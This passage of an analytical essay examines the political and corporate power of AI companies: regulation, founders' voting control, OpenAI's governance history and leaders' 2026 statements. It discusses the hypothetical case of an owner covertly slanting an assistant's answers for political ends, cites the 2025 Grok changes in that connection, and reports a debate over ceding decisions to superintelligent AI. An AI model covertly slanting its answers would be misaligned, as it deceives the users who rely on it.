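In May 2026, Colorado went further and repealed its broad law against discrimination by AI systems before most of it had taken effect. The replacement mainly requires companies to tell people when they use AI for certain decisions, such as hiring. The original law's sponsor, Brianna Titone, had complained that a committee reviewing it was full of industry representatives and had no consumer representatives. Companies have therefore been more successful at weakening state laws than at preventing them.

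Local voters have been harder to persuade, rejecting data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on November 3, 2026, according to Stan. The votes were more about electricity bills, water and land than the safety of AI models. So many defeats make building slower and more expensive, though a data center rejected in one town may just move to another. They also make federal land more valuable to the companies, since it may offer a way around local opposition.

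Three bills in Congress would go much further than the White House accord, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
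- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others in ways nobody intended. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

One of Leading the Future's main aims was to override stronger state laws, and none of the bills would do that. But none is law yet, and Trump could veto any that passed. The bills are good evidence that the companies have failed to keep strict regulation off the agenda, but not that Congress will adopt it.

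Disagreements between companies also limit their influence. Anthropic's allies and OpenAI's president funded opposite sides of the Bores race, and Nvidia and Anthropic want different rules on chip exports. But the companies seem to agree that they should write the technical standards themselves.

### Do political connections make companies less innovative?

Research on other industries suggests what could happen if AI companies' ties to government deepen. In *Connecting to Power* (2023), Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Francesca Lotti combined records on Italian companies, workers, patents and local politicians from 1993 to 2014. Companies with the largest market shares were much more likely than their competitors to employ a local politician, but much less likely to innovate.

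Connected companies also survived longer and grew faster in sales and staff, but not in productivity. Successful companies might simply attract politicians, so the researchers compared companies connected to politicians who had narrowly won or narrowly lost local elections, since luck partly decides very close races. A win still led to company growth without higher productivity. They argue that connections help a company deal with bureaucracy, which makes it harder for a more innovative newcomer to replace it.

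The leading AI developers don't fit this pattern so far. They have excellent political connections, but they also release better models every few months. A town councillor on an Italian company's payroll is also very different from an AI executive at the White House. The Italian results would be more relevant if a developer fell behind technically but kept growing because of government contracts, loans or favorable rules.

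Intel may already be an example among the chipmakers. It had fallen behind TSMC in making advanced chips when the US government bought a tenth of the company. Unlike the Italian local governments, the US government had a security reason to support a company, because a second maker of the most advanced chips would reduce the world's dependence on Taiwan. But it now owns part of a company that competes with others it regulates and subsidizes. The investment will have increased competition if chip designers such as Nvidia choose Intel's factories because the chips are good, but it will have protected a weaker company if they choose Intel to please the White House.

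## Would company leaders use power for ends other than profit?

A company that only wants money has good reasons to lobby for subsidies and weak rules, but little reason to annoy its customers. If the owner used its assistant to promote a political cause, some customers would leave. The wish for profit can therefore restrain an owner, and a simple formula gives the strength of that restraint:

*yearly cost of the owner's aim = customers who leave × yearly profit on each*

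Suppose the owner of an assistant with 100 million paying customers slants its answers. Ten million customers leave if switching is easy, but only one million leave if it is hard.

| Invented example | Easy to switch | Hard to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who leave | 10 million | 1 million |
| Yearly profit on each customer | $50 | $80 |
| Yearly cost to the company | $500 million | $80 million |
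| Part that falls on an owner with 10% of the shares | $50 million | $8 million |

The company can charge locked-in customers more, so it loses more money when one leaves. But so few leave that pursuing the owner's aim costs less than a sixth as much as it would without lock-in. It takes up 1% of the company's yearly profit instead of 10%.

Even a $500 million cost would not stop every owner. Musk spent nearly that much on the 2026 midterms. And if an owner controls a company while holding only a tenth of its shares, the other shareholders bear nine-tenths of the cost.

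The restraint is weaker still if customers don't notice the slant or don't bring in any profit. Only about one in eighteen of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for it early in 2026. If free users left, OpenAI would lose some advertising and some future subscribers, but not much immediate profit. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. Its AI business has always lost money, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An owner who can use money from other businesses to cover an assistant's losses can ignore the assistant's customers for longer.

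The formula leaves out fines, lawsuits and employees who resign in protest. These can cost a company more than lost customers do.

### Founders' votes at Google, Meta and xAI

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52% of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, according to a shareholder resolution in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Most of those votes come from a class of shares with ten votes each. That class made up only 7% of Alphabet's shares at the end of 2023, according to the British think tank Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024). At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has more than 61% of the votes, according to a similar resolution in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

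Meta's other shareholders can object, but they cannot outvote Mark Zuckerberg. In 2026, a proposal on the company's unequal voting rights received 26.5% support, according to *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted against it, more than two-thirds of the other votes must have been in favor.

These founders also have unusual pay. Page and Brin each take a salary of $1 a year, while much of the pay of Alphabet's hired chief executive, Sundar Pichai, depends on how Alphabet's shares perform against those of other large companies (Alphabet, *2026 Proxy Statement*). Zuckerberg also takes a $1 salary, with no bonus or new shares (Meta, 2026). The founders still gain when the share price rises because they own so many shares. But Pichai could lose his job for sacrificing profit to a personal cause, while nobody can dismiss Zuckerberg.

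Musk has even more control. He held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes when it filed to sell shares to the public in May 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Only the holders of a special class of shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he owns most of that class. Shareholders who want to sue the directors on the company's behalf must together own at least 3% of it. If SpaceX were worth $1 trillion, for example, they would need $30 billion of shares.

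SpaceX has tied Musk's pay partly to a non-financial aim. He could receive up to 1 billion shares if he meets goals that include a settlement of at least a million people on Mars, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX Filing Reveals $4.28 Billion Loss, Musk’s Tight Grip* (2026). SpaceX warns investors that its Moon and Mars projects may not make money for a long time even if they succeed. Investors know about this aim before they buy, but an owner who wanted an AI assistant to favor a politician would have no reason to disclose that goal.

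Yet Musk also behaves like an ordinary businessman. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors, for $1.25 billion a month, which over a year is about four-fifths of SpaceX's total revenue in 2025. Someone who wanted to control advanced AI above all else would hardly help a competitor build it, although the arrangement may also give Musk some leverage over Anthropic.

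### The nonprofit that controls OpenAI

OpenAI has no controlling founder. Its business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Altman, or someone designated in his place, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the Foundation's safety committee can stop the release.

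The Foundation's lack of independence from the company weakens this check. Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. To overrule the company, they would need at least four of those nine directors to vote with them for a majority.

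The Foundation also benefits from OpenAI's profits. Its interest in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It had only just received its stake, so the small grants may be weak evidence of its plans. Still, a charity with this much money in one company has a reason to protect the company's value. In July 2026, OpenAI added the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY to its boards as it considered a stock-market listing in 2027, according to Dina's *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026).

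### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, divides control between its founders and a group of trustees. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including electing the other three directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That share gives them no right to profits, though they own other shares that do. The public can buy only one of the company's five classes of shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

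Anthropic has a trust that can replace most of its board, a check that Meta and SpaceX don't have. It is less certain how much the trust could do against determined founders. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

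The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He had also seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. If the chief executive makes that decision alone, the trust's main remedy is to replace directors afterwards.

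### OpenAI's early emails

OpenAI's founders argued about who should control advanced AI years before they had a product to sell. Musk's lawsuit against the company made many of their emails public. In 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

By September 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. Two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Elon Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (AI that matches people at most kinds of work). They reminded him that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They also asked Sam Altman why he cared so much about becoming chief executive and how this related to his political goals.

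The emails could also be about money. The founders were dividing up a company they expected to be extremely valuable, and a majority of the shares would have given their owner most of the profit as well as control. In a private journal from the same year, which also became public through the lawsuit, Brockman asked himself what would "take me to $1B".

OpenAI says Musk told the others that he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. OpenAI was his opponent in court, so its account should be treated with caution, but the account is consistent with the pay award SpaceX has since given him. If the account is true, Musk wanted the money for a non-financial aim, so it makes little sense to ask whether profit or Mars was his real motive.

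The emails are better evidence than a public mission statement because the founders wrote them privately, to people who knew them well. They make it hard to believe that talk of controlling AI was only marketing. They are much weaker evidence of what any of these people would do with control of AI today.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission rather than its investors, and were willing to put a very valuable business at risk. The dismissal looks like an extreme case of putting other aims before profit, although an independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety.

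Altman returned within four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to resign, and Microsoft, its largest investor, had offered them jobs. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would have fallen through if the company collapsed. Common Wealth argues that the episode showed that OpenAI was a "Microsoft satellite", which Microsoft controlled through money and computing power without owning a majority of the shares.

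Profit therefore explains Altman's return well, but so does loyalty. Employees may have admired him, or thought the board had acted unfairly and explained itself badly. All of these reasons favored his return in 2023, so we can't tell from the crisis which mattered most.

The episode does show that legal control isn't enough to run an AI company. The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't develop AI without the staff. Employees could restrain an owner like Musk in the same way if he wanted something they found unacceptable, provided competitors would hire them. This restraint would be much weaker if AI systems took over most of the research.

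### Missions and what they cost

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic's is to develop it responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Such statements can be sincere and still be good for business, because they attract engineers who could earn very high pay elsewhere and reassure customers and regulators.

Investors don't seem to expect Anthropic's mission to cost them much. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that the company's duty to the public could make some investors value its shares less. But its market value rose by nearly half in the two weeks after it went public. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would pay for safety, perhaps to make it sound like a normal company. If he is right, the rise may only show that investors believed the prospectus.

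A decision that could lose a company money is better evidence of its aims than a mission statement. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is hard to explain by short-term profit alone because it put billions of dollars of other business at risk, although it also won the company publicity and may have helped it keep staff. Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's stock market listing for safety reasons probably cost the company less than it seems. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so it did not urgently need to list.

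### What leaders said about private power in 2026

In September 2026, Amodei said he was "uncomfortable" with private companies building AI. He suggested that companies and government should govern it jointly instead of leaving it to government alone (Bolt, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*). It is unusual for the head of a private AI company to say this shortly before selling shares in it.

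A cynic could say that joint governance would suit Anthropic very well, since the company would keep its property, avoid nationalization, and perhaps gain an official role in decisions about its competitors. Amodei could rebut this by supporting a specific arrangement that lets public officials overrule Anthropic even when doing so would badly hurt the company.

People in the AI industry argued publicly in November about giving power to AI itself. Axios reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

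Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest that he favored surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs a society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but many decisions fall between his two examples. An AI system that assesses benefit claims is completing a task, but if every office uses it, its developer's choices help determine who receives benefits. Competitors had a commercial reason to make Anthropic look extreme a week after its record share sale. Altman and Wang may well believe what they said, but their companies also build AI agents that make decisions without asking a person each time.

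Handing decisions to AI could increase an AI company's power even if nobody there wanted that. Whoever trains the AI has some influence over how it decides, and whoever runs it can change or withdraw it. Whether someone outside Anthropic could inspect and reverse the AI's decisions therefore matters more than whether Amodei personally favors handing them over.

### When other aims restrain a company

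The leaders' words and actions suggest that several of them care about more than money, especially about who controls advanced AI. This evidence does not show that any of them plans to use a product to gain political power. The 2025 changes to Grok come closest to showing this, but the public still does not know who ordered them or why.

An aim other than profit can also make a company safer. A leader who only wanted money would have accepted the Pentagon's terms, and would release a dangerous model if the expected profit exceeded the expected fines. But if customers can switch easily, a company that delays a model for safety reasons will lose many of them to competitors that didn't wait. Competition therefore makes it more expensive both to slant an assistant and to be cautious, while lock-in makes both less expensive.

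Anthropic seems to feel this pressure. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, the company will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to competitors unless its AI can help build better AI. A law that applied to every developer would remove most of the disadvantage of being careful, because customers couldn't switch to a faster developer.

Going public adds to the pressure to earn money. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to pay $417 billion for future leases of computing power and infrastructure. That is about six years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The founders can outvote new shareholders, but they still have to meet these lease payments. Employees whose savings are in Anthropic shares may also be less willing to support an expensive decision after the listing.

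Control can also pass to people with different aims. Anthropic's trust would gain power if enough of the founders left. SpaceX warns that if Musk sold enough of his special shares, another holder could take control of the company and change its direction. That person would also gain control of Grok and inherit its users, without having made any of Musk's promises about how to treat those users.
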